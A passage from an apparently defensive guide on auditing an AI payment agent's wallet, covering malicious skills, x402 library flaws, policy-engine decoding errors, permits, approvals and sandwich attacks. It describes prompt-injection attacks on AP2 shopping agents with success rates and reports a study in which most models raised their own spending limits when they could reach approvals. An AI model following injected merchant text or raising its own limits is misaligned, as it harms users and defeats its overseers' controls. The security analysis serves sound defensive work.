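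The connector also returns the result to the model, and that result can falsely say the supplier was paid. Like any other tool output, it could also contain hostile text. If the agent's record of payments comes from the connector, the record can look correct even when the money went elsewhere.

Even a connector that isn't malicious can misread amounts. In several European countries, an invoice for three thousand two hundred is written as 3.200,00, which poorly written code might read as 3.2. The auditor should send the connector a fixed set of requests, including amounts with cents and amounts in different formats, and compare each resulting transaction with one worked out separately. These tests don't need the model. They will find ordinary errors, but a malicious connector could recognise test traffic and process it correctly, as the router with the 50-request delay did.

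### Skills and other add-ons

A skill is a package, usually written instructions with some scripts, that an agent uses to do a task. People share skills through public registries. The scripts typically run with the agent's permissions, and the instructions go into the model's context. If the invoice agent's skill for opening PDF attachments came from such a registry, it could replace the bank details in every invoice before the model read them, or search the machine for credentials.

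*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that one malicious entry in a shared registry can spread to every agent that installs skills automatically. The survey compares this to malicious packages in ordinary software, except that a skill can do harm through the meaning of its instructions. A hash can confirm that a skill file hasn't changed, but not that its instructions are safe for a model to follow.

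The security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills for OpenClaw early in 2026, in a report cited by *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents. Such counts depend heavily on how the search was done, so two firms could publish very different totals without either being wrong. Registries change daily as people upload skills and moderators remove them, so scans a week apart cover different collections. One firm might count only skills that steal data, while another might include any with a serious security flaw. If an attacker uploads the same code under 100 names, a firm could count that as one finding or 100.

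Readers also can't calculate a rate from a total unless the report gives the number of skills the firm examined. For a small payment agent, the total matters less than whether anyone has read the skills the agent uses. The auditor should list every installed skill, remove those the agent doesn't need and read the rest in full, including the instructions. They should also check whether a skill downloads anything when it runs, because a review of the installed files wouldn't cover the downloaded content.

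### The blockchain data provider

The connector reads the blockchain through a node service, which receives the wallet's addresses and any transaction sent through it. The service can't alter a signed transaction, but it can return false data while the connector is building the transaction.

For example, USDC has six decimal places, so the connector multiplies 3,200 by a million. If the node service falsely reported seven, the connector would multiply by ten million, and the signed transaction would pay the supplier 32,000 USDC. The policy engine should refuse this payment because it exceeds the $5,000 cap. But if the engine gets the number of decimal places from the same service, it will convert the amount back to 3,200 and accept it.

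Facts that don't change, such as USDC's contract address and number of decimal places, should be in the policy settings. For facts that do change, such as prices and balances, the company can compare answers from two providers or run its own node. The auditor should confirm that the two providers don't both buy their data from a third. An Ethereum node can also supply a cryptographic proof of a stored value, such as a balance, and software can check the proof against a trusted block.

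To test this part, the auditor replaces the node service with a stand-in that gives one false answer at a time, and records which answers change the transaction. One false answer should be that a completed payment never happened, because the agent may then pay the supplier again.

### The x402 payment library

Some agents buy data or computing services as they work. x402 is an open standard for making these payments within ordinary web requests. According to Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, the agent asks for something, the server replies with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. The server can use a separate service called a facilitator to check the payment and settle it on the blockchain.

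On 22 October 2026 the security firm V12 disclosed flaws in the official x402 libraries, which many developers would use to add such payments to an agent. According to The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026), the most serious flaw for wallet owners was a missing limit. A server can offer several ways to pay, each with its own amount, token and recipient. By default, the library took the first one and set no maximum.

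A dishonest service could exploit this by first charging a small, normal price, which would reveal the wallet's address and so its public balance. On the next request, it could ask for the entire balance. If the agent signed payments automatically and its developer had set no limit, it could approve the payment. This could happen without the model misreading anything, because the library handled the price.

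If the invented company had let its agent buy credit reports through x402, using a library with direct access to the signing credential, the service selling the reports could have asked for all 200,000 USDC. An x402 payment in USDC can be a signed message that the recipient or facilitator submits, so a policy engine that inspects only the wallet's own transactions would not check it.

V12 found 25 flaws and rated three critical. The second critical flaw affected sellers. On the Solana blockchain, one version of the facilitator code accepted an allowance as if it were a payment, so a buyer could get a paid service without transferring any tokens. The third affected logins. The library would sign a login message for one website at the request of another, which could let a dishonest server log in as the agent elsewhere. According to *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* (Antipov, 2026), V12's test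 produced such a signature but did not take over a real account.

The x402 Foundation, which maintains the libraries, had fixed all three in releases on 18 August, two months before the disclosure. The fixed versions are 2.23.0 for TypeScript, 2.20.0 for Python and 2.23.0 for Go. By default, they limit each payment to $1 and accept only dollar-backed tokens that the library recognises. Developers still have to set an overall budget, since a service could charge $1 for each of 5,000 requests. Base's developer guide *call a paid service* recommends limits per request and per session, both applied before anything is signed.

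V12 sells automated code audits and so benefits from publicity, but the foundation's releases confirm that the limit was new. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any real attacks.

The foundation published no security advisory for these flaws, and its release notes didn't describe the fixes as security-related. The Hacker News checked the last vulnerable versions on 23 October and found no warnings from the audit tool of npm, the standard source for TypeScript packages, or on PyPI, the standard source for Python packages. An auditor who relied on those sources for warnings would have passed a library with no spending limit.

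Someone who searched further might have found GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (March 2026), which covers a different flaw and says that users' funds are not affected. That was true of the March flaw, but a hurried reader could conclude that the whole library is safe.

### Fixing versions and restricting the network

The auditor first checks that the company is running the software it thinks it is. The auditor hashes the connector, its packages and any skills on the live machine, then compares the results with the hashes of the recorded versions and of the makers' published releases. Automatic updates should be off, so that nothing changes between the audit and the next payment unless someone decides to change it.

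A matching hash shows that the company has the file the maker published, but not that the file is safe, because attackers sometimes get malicious code into an official release. Pinning a version can also keep an old flaw in place, as it would for a company that pinned its x402 library in July. Someone therefore has to read the release notes regularly and decide when to update.

Next, the auditor restricts where each program can connect, because a stolen credential is much less useful to an attacker if the program that read it can't send it anywhere. The invoice agent's connector needs to reach only the node service and the policy engine. The PDF tool needs no network access. To test the restrictions, the auditor tries to reach an outside server from each program, using that program's normal permissions.

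These limits don't help against a service that the agent has to contact. The router already receives every invoice and returns every payment request, so it can misuse both without opening a new connection. The remaining checks examine the transaction itself for changes made by such a service.

### Rebuilding one supplier payment

The auditor chooses the payment of 3,200 USDC and collects four records of it:

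1. the original email from the mail server, and the company's list of supplier addresses on that date;
2. the request that arrived from the router;
3. the transaction that the policy engine approved;
4. the signed transaction, from the signing service's log and from the blockchain.

The agent and the connector must not be able to edit these records. The auditor then writes a small program that rebuilds the transaction from the first record alone. This program shouldn't share code with the connector, or it could repeat the connector's mistakes. It takes the amount from the invoice, the recipient from the supplier list, and the USDC contract address from Circle's website.

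In this example, the supplier's address is the byte 11 repeated 20 times, to make it easy to see. The amount is 3,200,000,000 units, or bebc2000 in hexadecimal. The rebuilt calldata has 68 bytes:

```
Function    a9059cbb
Recipient   0000000000000000000000001111111111111111111111111111111111111111
Amount      00000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000bebc2000
```

The auditor compares this byte by byte with the signed transaction's data field, and all 68 bytes match. The "to" field should contain the USDC contract's address, and the "value" field should be zero. The transaction should also specify the main Ethereum network, because the same address can exist on several networks.

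An invoice doesn't determine the network fee, so the auditor checks the fee against a reasonable maximum. A compromised connector could set an excessive fee on a correct payment. Ethereum charges for each unit of computation, called gas. If a transfer used 50,000 units at 0.0002 ETH each, the fee would be 10 ETH, or $25,000 at the example's price, even though the supplier received exactly 3,200 USDC.

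Some signing services receive and log only a hash of the transaction. In that case, the auditor adds the sequence number and fee fields from the approved transaction to the rebuilt one, computes its hash and compares it with the logged one. A match confirms every byte of the transaction. If the hashes differ, the auditor has to look at the transaction on the blockchain to find out which field is different.

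The auditor should also confirm that the method detects tampering. On a test copy of the system, the auditor replaces the router with a stand-in that changes the recipient to the byte 99 repeated 20 times. The connector builds what it receives, so the second, third and fourth records agree. Only the transaction rebuilt from the email and supplier list differs, in the 20 bytes of the address, so an auditor who started from the logged request would miss the change.

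| Where the records first disagree | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Between the invoice and the request | The model or the router |
| Between the request and the approved transaction | The connector, a skill or the node service |
| Between the approved and signed transactions | The signer, or someone else with its credential |

The first row has two possible causes, because a manipulated model and a malicious router can produce the same request. The provider's record of its response would show which one it was, if the company can get it. Running the invoice again gives weaker evidence, since the model's output can vary and the router can behave differently the second time.

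Once the program exists, the auditor can run it on every past payment with little extra effort. The auditor should also work backward from the signing service's log, matching each signature to an invoice. A signature with no invoice could be a payment made with a stolen credential, or a signed message that hasn't yet reached the blockchain. For x402 payments, the seller's terms and the signed payment travel in separate parts of the web request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, so the company can log both and compare them in the same way.

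The company can also run the comparison before each signature and stop any payment that doesn't match, whereas a later comparison can only show where the money went. With ten suppliers and one token, this needs little code.

### A valid signature on a bad decision

A transaction can match the invoice exactly and still be one the company shouldn't have made. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) demonstrates this with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which agents use to shop for people. AP2 produces three signed records for each purchase: what the user wants, what is in the cart, and which payment method to use. Anyone can verify that nobody altered the records, but they don't show why the agent chose that product.

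The researchers played a merchant who controls the text of a product description. They tried three attacks on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. One attack got the agent to fetch another user's payment details and worked 90% of the time. Another got the agent to put together a cart that didn't match what the user had been shown and worked 56% of the time.

The third attack used a factual claim, for instance about stock, rather than an instruction. The claim was meant to make the agent choose a more expensive product than it would otherwise have bought, and this worked 73.3% of the time. Training a model to ignore injected commands may not help here, because a shopping agent is supposed to consider facts about products.

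These rates come from sample code that left most of its protections unused. AP2 lets developers set limits, such as permitted payees and a price range, but the sample agent left them empty. Results also varied widely by model. The third attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies.

The researchers' own defence ties each cart to the listing that the user saw, and each request for payment details to the session that made it. It blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchases. It couldn't block the third, because a cart with the more expensive product matches its listing. Instead, it asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise.

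The invoice agent has the same weakness when a real supplier overcharges. A sentence in the invoice saying that prices rose this month might lead the model to accept the higher amount, and the rebuilt transaction would match the signed one because both took the amount from the invoice. To catch this, the company has to compare the invoice with a record the supplier didn't write, such as the company's own purchase order. The auditor should ask whether such a record exists for each payment, and whether any code reads it before the money leaves.

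## Testing the rules that limit what the agent may sign

The invoice company can't be sure that its model will resist every hostile email, or that every program between the model and the signer can be trusted. Its policy engine therefore has to reject a bad transaction no matter what produced it. To test the engine, the auditor bypasses the model and sends finished transactions directly to a copy of the engine that handles only test tokens.

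Each rule needs at least three tests: a transaction exactly at the limit, one just over it, and one that the policy engine can't interpret. The engine should accept only the first. Zealynx's *When LLMs Sign Transactions* recommends that a policy engine fail closed, meaning that it refuses any action it can't classify with confidence.

### A test for each rule

| Rule | Test | Result for the invoice agent |
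|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 100 USDC to an address that isn't a supplier's | Accepted |
| Contract | A call to an unknown contract | Refused |
| Function | A call to the USDC contract that isn't a transfer | Refused |
| Token | A transfer of a different token | Refused |
| Amount per transaction | 5,000 USDC, then 5,000.01 | Accepted, then refused |
| Amount per period | With 18,000 USDC already spent that day, 2,000.01 USDC, then 2,000 | Refused, then accepted |
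| Allowance size | An allowance of 1 USDC, then an unlimited one | Both refused |
| Network | A valid payment marked for another network | Refused |
| Expiry | A valid payment dated a year ahead | Accepted, because the agent's permission has no end date |

The recipient result is the most serious because it confirms that an injected email could make the agent send a stranger up to $20,000 a day. Allowing payments only to the ten suppliers' addresses would fix this. The new rule also has to cover swaps, because many exchange functions let the caller choose which address receives the tokens. In the example, the engine accepts a swap of 5,000 USDC that delivers the ETH to the auditor's address.

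The authority map left open whether the agent could grant a new allowance. The refusals show that it can't, but the exchange still has the unlimited allowance that the company granted earlier.

A missing end date matters most when people forget that an agent exists. An expiry rule needs its own test to confirm that it fails closed, refusing to sign when a date arrives in the wrong format. The open-source engine in Docs.rs' *policy_engine.rs* refuses a request if it can't read the current time or the expiry date.

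The auditor also sends a transaction whose description gives the amount as 32 USDC but whose calldata specifies 32,000. The invoice agent's engine refuses it, which shows that the engine decodes the calldata instead of relying on the connector's description.

### The token-transfer decoding error

Many engines would fail that last test because they check only a transaction's "to" and "value" fields, which are the same for every USDC payment.

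| | Payment to a supplier | Theft of the whole balance |
|---|---|---|
| "To" field | USDC contract | USDC contract |
| "Value" field | 0 | 0 |
| Recipient, in the calldata | Supplier | Attacker |
| Amount, in the calldata | 3,200 USDC | 200,000 USDC |

If a company used a recipient list with such an engine, no USDC payment would go through until the company added the USDC contract to the list. After that, every USDC payment would go through, and a $5,000 cap on "value" would not block any of them.

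The error is common in published examples. QuillAudits gives sample code for a policy engine that compares "to" with a list of permitted contracts and adds up "value" to enforce a spending cap. A token transfer has a "value" of zero, so USDC payments would never count towards the cap. An example in Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, the reference page for the exchange's signing rules, begins with a rule that accepts any transaction with a "value" of up to 1 ETH. This rule would accept a token transfer of any size to anyone, and would also accept an unlimited allowance.

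Privy provides wallets to developers, and the rule in its *Allowlist a specific smart contract* accepts any call to the USDC contract. The signing service Turnkey offers a fallback rule that also checks the first four bytes of the calldata, which identify the function being called. That would block an allowance but not a transfer of the whole balance to a stranger. Remote OpenClaw's *Wallet Policy Generator*, an add-on that drafts wallet rules, suggests identifying allowances by their zero value, but every USDC payment also has zero value.

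These examples mainly show developers how to write a rule, and the same companies provide ways to write a better one. Coinbase's engine can decode the function and its arguments. Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* describes a rule that refers to a transfer's amount and recipient by name and limits both. It advises against rules that read values from the calldata by position, because they can stop working without warning if the encoding changes. Developers often copy examples, though, so the auditor should send the engine both transactions in the table above. If the engine accepts the theft, its rule probably has the error.

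An engine can also decode the right field but use the wrong units. Coinbase's reference describes an example as limiting transfers to 10,000 USDC but writes the limit as 10000, which is one cent in USDC's units. A similar rule in Coinbase's *EVM policies* has the limit 10000000000, which is $10,000. Setting the limit too low would block nearly every payment, and somebody would notice it quickly. Setting it too high is more dangerous. Many tokens have 18 decimal places, and a developer who assumed the same of USDC would set an intended $10,000 limit at ten quadrillion dollars.

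The USDC example in Coinbase's reference has two other gaps. It limits the amount but not the recipient. It also restricts the network when the engine signs and sends a transaction, but not when it only signs one, so the auditor tests both operations.

### What an amount cap does: the February 2026 giveaway

The most detailed account of Lobstar Wilde's mistaken $450,000 gift is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's owner, pashpashpash. He had given the agent an X account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who asked for money.

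Then a software error made the agent's session unusable, and the owner started a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but it had lost the information that its wallet already held a large number of tokens. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance. It mistook the wallet's entire balance of 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

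Other accounts differ on the details. Marino and Juels put the intended gift at $100. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, and ForkLog reports that their price rose quickly after the transfer. ForkLog also quotes a user on X who thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and misread a number by a factor of a thousand. The owner's explanation is more credible because he could read the agent's records.

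A cap of $500 per transfer would have prevented the loss under either explanation, because the agent requested a transfer about 900 times that large. Code can enforce a cap regardless of why the agent chose an amount. A list of approved recipients would have helped little, since this agent's purpose was to give money to strangers.

The cap would have had to cover the right token. This transfer would have counted as zero under a limit on SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency. A dollar limit would have needed a reliable price for a token only a few days old. A simpler rule is to block transfers of any token that doesn't have its own limit, which also covers tokens that other people send to the wallet unasked. The owner may have thought he was risking only the $50,000 he put in, but other people's deposits raised the possible loss to nine times that.

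A cap wouldn't have corrected the agent's error about its balance. The agent could have tried again with a smaller amount, or made the same mistake with the next person who asked, so it would also have needed a daily limit. By that evening the wallet held over $300,000 because the publicity had generated trading fees, but a company that pays invoices can't expect to recover a loss that way.

### Batches, replaced code and simultaneous requests

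A batch carries out several calls in one transaction. Its "to" field may hold the wallet's own address or that of a contract that forwards the calls, so an engine that decodes only the outer call can miss the calls inside it. The auditor sends one batch that pays a supplier and then grants an allowance, and another that makes ten payments of 4,900 USDC. The engine should check every call and count the combined amount towards the caps.

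Turnkey publishes rules that fix the number of calls in a batch and restrict which contract each call can reach. If the permitted contract is USDC, these rules have the same decoding error unless they also check each call's recipient and amount. The invoice agent doesn't need batches, and its engine rejects them all.

A list of permitted contracts contains addresses, but the code behind an address can change. Many contracts are proxies, which keep one address and pass each call to a second contract that an administrator can replace. The address on the list still matches after a replacement. USDC is a proxy, so anyone who uses it has to trust Circle with this power. The auditor finds out who can replace the exchange's code and whether they have to announce the change in advance. The auditor then replaces that code on the test copy to see whether the engine stops calling the exchange. In the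 example, the engine doesn't stop, because it compares only the address. Zealynx says a trading agent shouldn't accept an upgrade of the contract that routes its swaps until someone has reviewed it.

Caps can also fail when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent $16,000 today and two payments of $4,000 reach the engine at the same moment. If the engine reads the total for both before updating it for either, each payment appears to bring the total to exactly $20,000. The engine approves both, and the agent has spent $24,000.

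QuillAudits' sample engine could fail like this if it handled several requests at once, because it checks the total in one step and updates it in another. It also keeps the total in memory, so restarting the engine would reset the total to zero. The auditor tests for both problems by sending 20 identical requests at once and by restarting the engine halfway through the day. To prevent both, the engine should reserve the amount in a single database operation before it requests a signature, and release the reservation only when the transaction can no longer execute. The invoice agent's engine does this and passes. Coinbase's reference lists no rule that keeps a running total, so a company that relied on Coinbase's rules would have to count daily spending elsewhere.

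### Permits

A permit is a signed message that grants an allowance. It contains the owner of the tokens, who may spend them, the amount, a sequence number and a deadline. Anyone with a copy can submit it to the token contract and pay the network fee. The wallet never sends a transaction, so a policy engine that checks only transactions cannot block the permit.

Permits use a format called typed data, which has named fields that software can read. One field identifies the contract that will verify the signature. Silence Laboratories, a company that makes signing software, publishes a rule that accepts typed data only for one chosen contract. If the agent needs to sign messages only for a contract other than USDC's, this rule would block a USDC permit.

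The rule wouldn't be enough for an agent that buys data through x402, because the USDC contract verifies both x402 payment messages and permits. The engine would also have to check the message type, the recipient of the money or allowance, the amount and the deadline. Privy's example is much looser. Its second rule accepts any typed data marked for the Base network, so it would allow a permit for the wallet's entire USDC balance on Base.

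A service that signs hashes can't distinguish a permit from a complete transaction. According to Coinbase's guide to its engine, transactions, typed data and hashes are separate operations, so a rule for one doesn't cover the others. The reference adds that a rule for hashes can't have conditions, so the company must accept all hashes or refuse them all, and most payment agents should refuse them.

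The auditor therefore requests a permit by every route to the signer. The invoice agent's policy engine forwards only transactions, so neither the model nor the connector can obtain a permit. But the signing service signs a permit for 200,000 USDC when the auditor requests it with the API credential. This doesn't increase the amount a thief with that credential could take, but it means that monitoring the wallet's outgoing transactions wouldn't give advance warning of the theft.

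### Limits in a service and limits in the wallet

As the signing service's behaviour shows, the main weakness of an off-chain engine is that its rules apply only to requests that pass through it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing firm limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software running the agent misbehaves. A smart-contract wallet makes this possible.

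MetaMask's Delegation Framework is one way to limit what an agent can do with a wallet. The wallet's owner gives another account, the delegate, permission to act under certain conditions. Contracts called enforcers check those conditions each time the delegate uses the permission. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze (2025), in *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025*, reviewed an enforcer that limits how much of each token a delegate can transfer per period. They did the review for Diligence, the audit business of Consensys, which also makes MetaMask, so it wasn't independent, but the report includes much of the relevant code.

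The enforcer decodes each request as follows:

1. If the calldata is 68 bytes long, the enforcer treats the request as a token transfer. It requires a "value" of zero and the four bytes that select the transfer function, and it reads the amount from the last 32 bytes.
2. If there is no calldata, it treats the request as an ETH payment and reads the amount from "value".
3. It refuses calldata of any other length, and it refuses batches.

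This avoids the decoding error for amounts. It also blocks new allowances, because it checks which function the calldata selects. However, the enforcer never reads the 32 bytes that contain the recipient. If the invoice company used only this enforcer, with a limit of 20,000 USDC per day, a thief with the delegate's key could collect that amount every day. The company would need further conditions to restrict payments to the ten suppliers and to cap each payment at $5,000.

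The enforcer has no expiry date either. MetaMask told the reviewers this was intentional, because owners can add a separate time condition. The review includes code from two related enforcers, which keep a separate counter for each delegation. Two delegations of 20,000 USDC per day would therefore allow 40,000 USDC per day in total, so the auditor has to find every active delegation.

The framework's swap contract accepted price data signed by a MetaMask service and didn't check that the user received a minimum amount. When the reviewers recommended such a check, MetaMask answered that it trusted its service to supply proper data. The contract's owners can also change whose signature it accepts. A company that moved its limits onto the blockchain would therefore still depend on MetaMask's service and the contract's owners whenever it swapped tokens this way.

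ERC-8196, a proposed Ethereum standard, describes a wallet that acts only within a policy the owner sets. It's meant for agents that run on someone else's computers, where the host could steal a key or interfere with the agent. A policy lists the permitted actions and contracts, the most the agent can spend per transaction, start and end dates, and, optionally, a daily limit.

The proposal expresses both spending limits in wei, the smallest unit of ETH, and has no field for a token's recipient or amount. A wallet that implemented only these fields and permitted calls to USDC could therefore have the decoding error built in. Developers can add their own checks, so the auditor has to test the wallet itself rather than rely on a claim that it follows the standard.

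Two other details of ERC-8196 could mislead an auditor. The field "minVerificationScore" sets a maximum. Lower scores mean lower risk, so an employee who entered a high number to be safe would weaken the check. The standard function for reading a policy leaves out the permitted contracts and the daily limit, so the auditor has to find those in the transaction that registered the policy.

An auditor should also not confuse ERC-8196 with ERC-8004. The ERC-8196 proposal describes ERC-8004 as a register of agents' identities, although Mao and colleagues write that ERC-8004 introduces spending limits. A supplier's claim that its wallet "supports ERC-8004" therefore doesn't show that the wallet enforces any limits.

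The table assumes that the limits themselves are complete and correct.

| What the attacker controls | Off-chain engine | Smart-contract wallet |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's host | The limits hold, unless the host has a credential for the signer | The limits hold |
| The engine's server, or the signing credential | The limits fail | The limits hold |
| An account that can change the rules | The limits fail | The limits fail |

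An off-chain engine costs little per payment and can consult information that isn't on the blockchain, such as a purchase order, but the company has to run and protect the server. With a smart-contract wallet, the company has to pay a network fee for every check, move its money to the new wallet, and have the contract code for the rules audited.

Complicated rules can require too much computation to run on the blockchain. A review of MetaMask's enforcer found that it searched its list of tokens from the beginning for each transfer. MetaMask wanted to support lists of 100 tokens, and searching a list that long could have required more computation than one block allows. The delegate would then have been unable to move the tokens near the end of the list. MetaMask fixed this by letting the caller state the token's position. For the invoice company, checking ten addresses and two caps would take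 little enough computation to do in the wallet's code, and the off-chain engine could still compare invoices with purchase orders.

A smart-contract wallet also needs a permit test. Some token contracts call the wallet's code to check whether a signed message is valid, and that code may not apply the limits it uses for payments.

### Who can change the rules

An attacker who can raise a limit doesn't need to get around it, so the auditor tries to change the rules with every credential and account that the agent's software can use. With Coinbase's engine, for example, an API key needs a particular permission to change policies, so the auditor confirms that the agent's key doesn't have it.

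The auditor repeats the test with each employee's access. In the example, one clerk raises the cap on the test copy from $5,000 to $50,000, and the engine applies the new value immediately without requiring a second person's approval. The auditor can now replace "unknown" in the authority map with the finding that any one of these employees could empty the wallet alone.

Some systems treat a rule change as more sensitive than a payment. *Policy examples*, from Ripple, which sells software for storing cryptocurrency, requires four approvals for a rule change, two from people who manage the rules and two from the compliance department. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, classifies a budget increase as a critical change and requires the owner's biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint. Four approvers may be too many for a small company, but requiring two would prevent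 the change that the clerk made. One person should be able to lower a limit alone, because the change may be urgent.

With a smart-contract wallet, this problem lies instead with the owner's key and with anyone who can replace the code of the wallet or its enforcers. The auditor tests those powers the same way.

The agent may try to change its own limits. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports on a 2026 study from Cornell Tech and Yale in which most of the tested models raised their own spending limits when they could access the approvals. The agent must therefore have no access to whatever proves that a person agreed to a change. The auditor lists everything the agent can read or operate, then checks that those items alone are not enough to complete an approval. Instructing the model not to approve its own requests doesn't meet this requirement.

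### When a person should approve a payment

The same requirement applies when a person approves individual payments. For the invoice agent, a person should approve:

- the first payment to a new address;
- any payment above a set amount;
- any new allowance or permit, if the company ever needs one;
- the first call to a contract after its code has changed.

Zealynx also recommends a waiting period for sensitive actions.

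The best argument for having a person approve every payment is that they might notice an overcharge that no rule covers. Coinbase argued against such approval when it launched a set of wallets for agents in February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes the company's complaint that agents get "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". The wallets instead have limits per session and per transaction. Coinbase profits when agents spend more freely, but delay is a real problem for some agents. Mao and colleagues note that waiting for several signatures may be too slow for frequent trading.

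Requiring a person to approve every payment causes delay, which matters little for an invoice due in two weeks. The bigger problem is that approvers stop reading closely, as in the attack that Algithami describes. A company that pays three invoices a day could reasonably have someone check them all, but one that pays 300 would get more careful checks by asking for approval only when a payment is large or unusual.

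An attacker can avoid an approval threshold by splitting a payment. If the invoice company required approval above $2,000, ten payments of $1,999 would each fall below the threshold and together stay under the daily cap, so $19,990 could leave without approval. The threshold should therefore apply to the total paid over a period, both to each recipient and to all recipients combined. The auditor tests this with a series of payments just under the limit.

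Approval should apply to one exact transaction. If the approver only clicks a button marked "approve payment to supplier", the software can attach that approval to a different amount or address. Zealynx says the approver should see the token, amount, recipient, network, function and deadline, along with the spender if the transaction grants an allowance. The approver's device can then sign a hash of that transaction, and the policy engine can refuse any transaction with a different hash.

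To test whether an approval covers only the payment it was given for, the auditor obtains approval for a payment of 3,200 USDC, then submits it three times, changing only the recipient, the amount or the network each time. The engine should refuse all three. It should also refuse a second payment that relies on the same approval.

The details on the approver's screen have to come from software that decodes the transaction independently of the agent and the connector. If they came from the connector, a compromised connector could display the supplier's address while submitting a payment to the attacker's. The agent's explanation of the payment can't replace these details, because a model can give a convincing reason for a harmful transaction.

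Prices can move after a person approves a swap, so the approval should also state the smallest amount the company will accept in return and expire within minutes.

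## Checking that the transaction executed is the one that was checked

A policy engine may decode every field of a transaction and still be unable to determine its result. The fields of a 3,200 USDC payment include the amount transferred, but an order to swap 5,000 USDC for ETH doesn't fix how much ETH comes back. The exchange's contract calculates that amount when the swap executes, from the state of the blockchain at that moment. The auditor has to find out how the company predicts the result before signing, and what happens if the prediction is wrong.

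### Simulation and state drift

A simulation is a trial run of a transaction before signing. Software copies the current blockchain state to a private test node, executes the transaction there, and compares the wallet's balances and allowances before and after. Many wallets show the result as a preview of what the user will send and receive. A simulation can catch problems that rules on calldata miss, such as a fake exchange that quotes a fair price but pays out 1% of it.

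A transaction executes after it is checked, and the blockchain's state may change in between. Any such change is called state drift. Other people's transactions cause it all the time, usually harmlessly, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft of 143.45 ETH, worth about $460,895. A phishing site offered the victim some ETH to claim, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount arriving. The attackers then changed their contract's state. The victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

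A fresh simulation at signing should have revealed this theft, because the attackers made their change before the victim signed. Scam Sniffer, which sells protection against such scams, recommends that wallets refresh their simulations and show the block number each one used. Refreshing doesn't help when the change comes after signing but before the transaction is included in a block.

### A price moved before the trade

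Many exchanges keep a pool of two tokens and set the price with a formula that holds the product of the two balances constant. Suppose the invoice agent's exchange has a pool of 1,000,000 USDC and 400 ETH. A simulation shows that 5,000 USDC will buy 1.990 ETH. An attacker sees the pending swap and trades just before and just after it, which is called a sandwich attack.

| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | What the trader receives |
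|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 400.00 | |
| Attacker spends 100,000 USDC | 1,100,000 | 363.64 | 36.36 ETH |
| Company spends 5,000 USDC | 1,105,000 | 361.99 | 1.645 ETH |
| Attacker sells the 36.36 ETH | 1,004,130 | 398.35 | 100,870 USDC |

Ignoring fees, the company receives 0.345 ETH less than the simulation showed, a loss of about $862, and the attacker makes about $870. A typical exchange fee of 0.3% on each of the attacker's trades would reduce the attacker's profit by about $600, so small swaps are less attractive targets than large ones.

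A trader can set a minimum output for a swap, and the exchange cancels the swap if it would pay less. Traders can also keep transactions out of the public queue by sending them privately to the companies that assemble blocks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted 117,581 sandwich attacks on public Ethereum transactions in November and December 2024, and 2,932 on private ones. Private swaps outnumbered public ones by about five to two in those months, so private submission seems to help a great deal. However, some private swaps may have come from trading bots that would be poor targets anyway. The median loss for private victims was $26.85.

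*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) covers three years of attacks on transactions that had some privacy protection, and reports 30,607 attacks on Ethereum and 28 million on Solana. On Ethereum, some private transactions pass through auctions that reveal details to traders, and those details may be enough for an attack. Others become public when the network drops the block that contained them.

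The risk also depends on the network. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* that sandwich attacks are rare and unprofitable on rollups with private queues. Rollups are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Heimbach and colleagues found no sandwich attacks on the rollup Arbitrum, but 1,889 on Base, which has a similar design. They caution that such counts measure what attackers currently do, not what they could do. An auditor should therefore test a swap's minimum output even if the company submits its transactions privately.

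### A contract upgraded before execution

The invoice agent's policy engine compares only the exchange's address, so it keeps calling the exchange even after the exchange's code changes. If an administrator replaces that code just after a simulation, the simulation describes a program that no longer runs at that address.

In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 37 security incidents involving contract upgrades. In 14 of them, someone used an upgrade to insert malicious code, usually after stealing an administrator's private key. These 14 incidents caused losses of $115 million. In one case, the new code took whatever tokens users had allowed the contract to spend.

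Block explorers, which are websites that display blockchain data, don't reliably show the code a contract uses. The same study found that the main Ethereum explorer showed the wrong code for 319 contracts. An explorer reads the code's address from a standard storage location, and a dishonest developer can put a decoy address there while the contract runs different code. An auditor can instead simulate a call and record which addresses supply the code that runs.

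### A token whose fee is raised

Some tokens take a fee from each transfer, and the contract's owner can change it. *CRPWarner* (2024) describes contracts that let the owner set the fee at any level, so that at 100% the owner receives the whole transfer. *From Viral to Void* (2026) gives the example of Second Uncle Coin, launched in July 2022, whose owner could raise the fee from 0% to 100% with no waiting period. A simulation run before the increase would show a normal sale.

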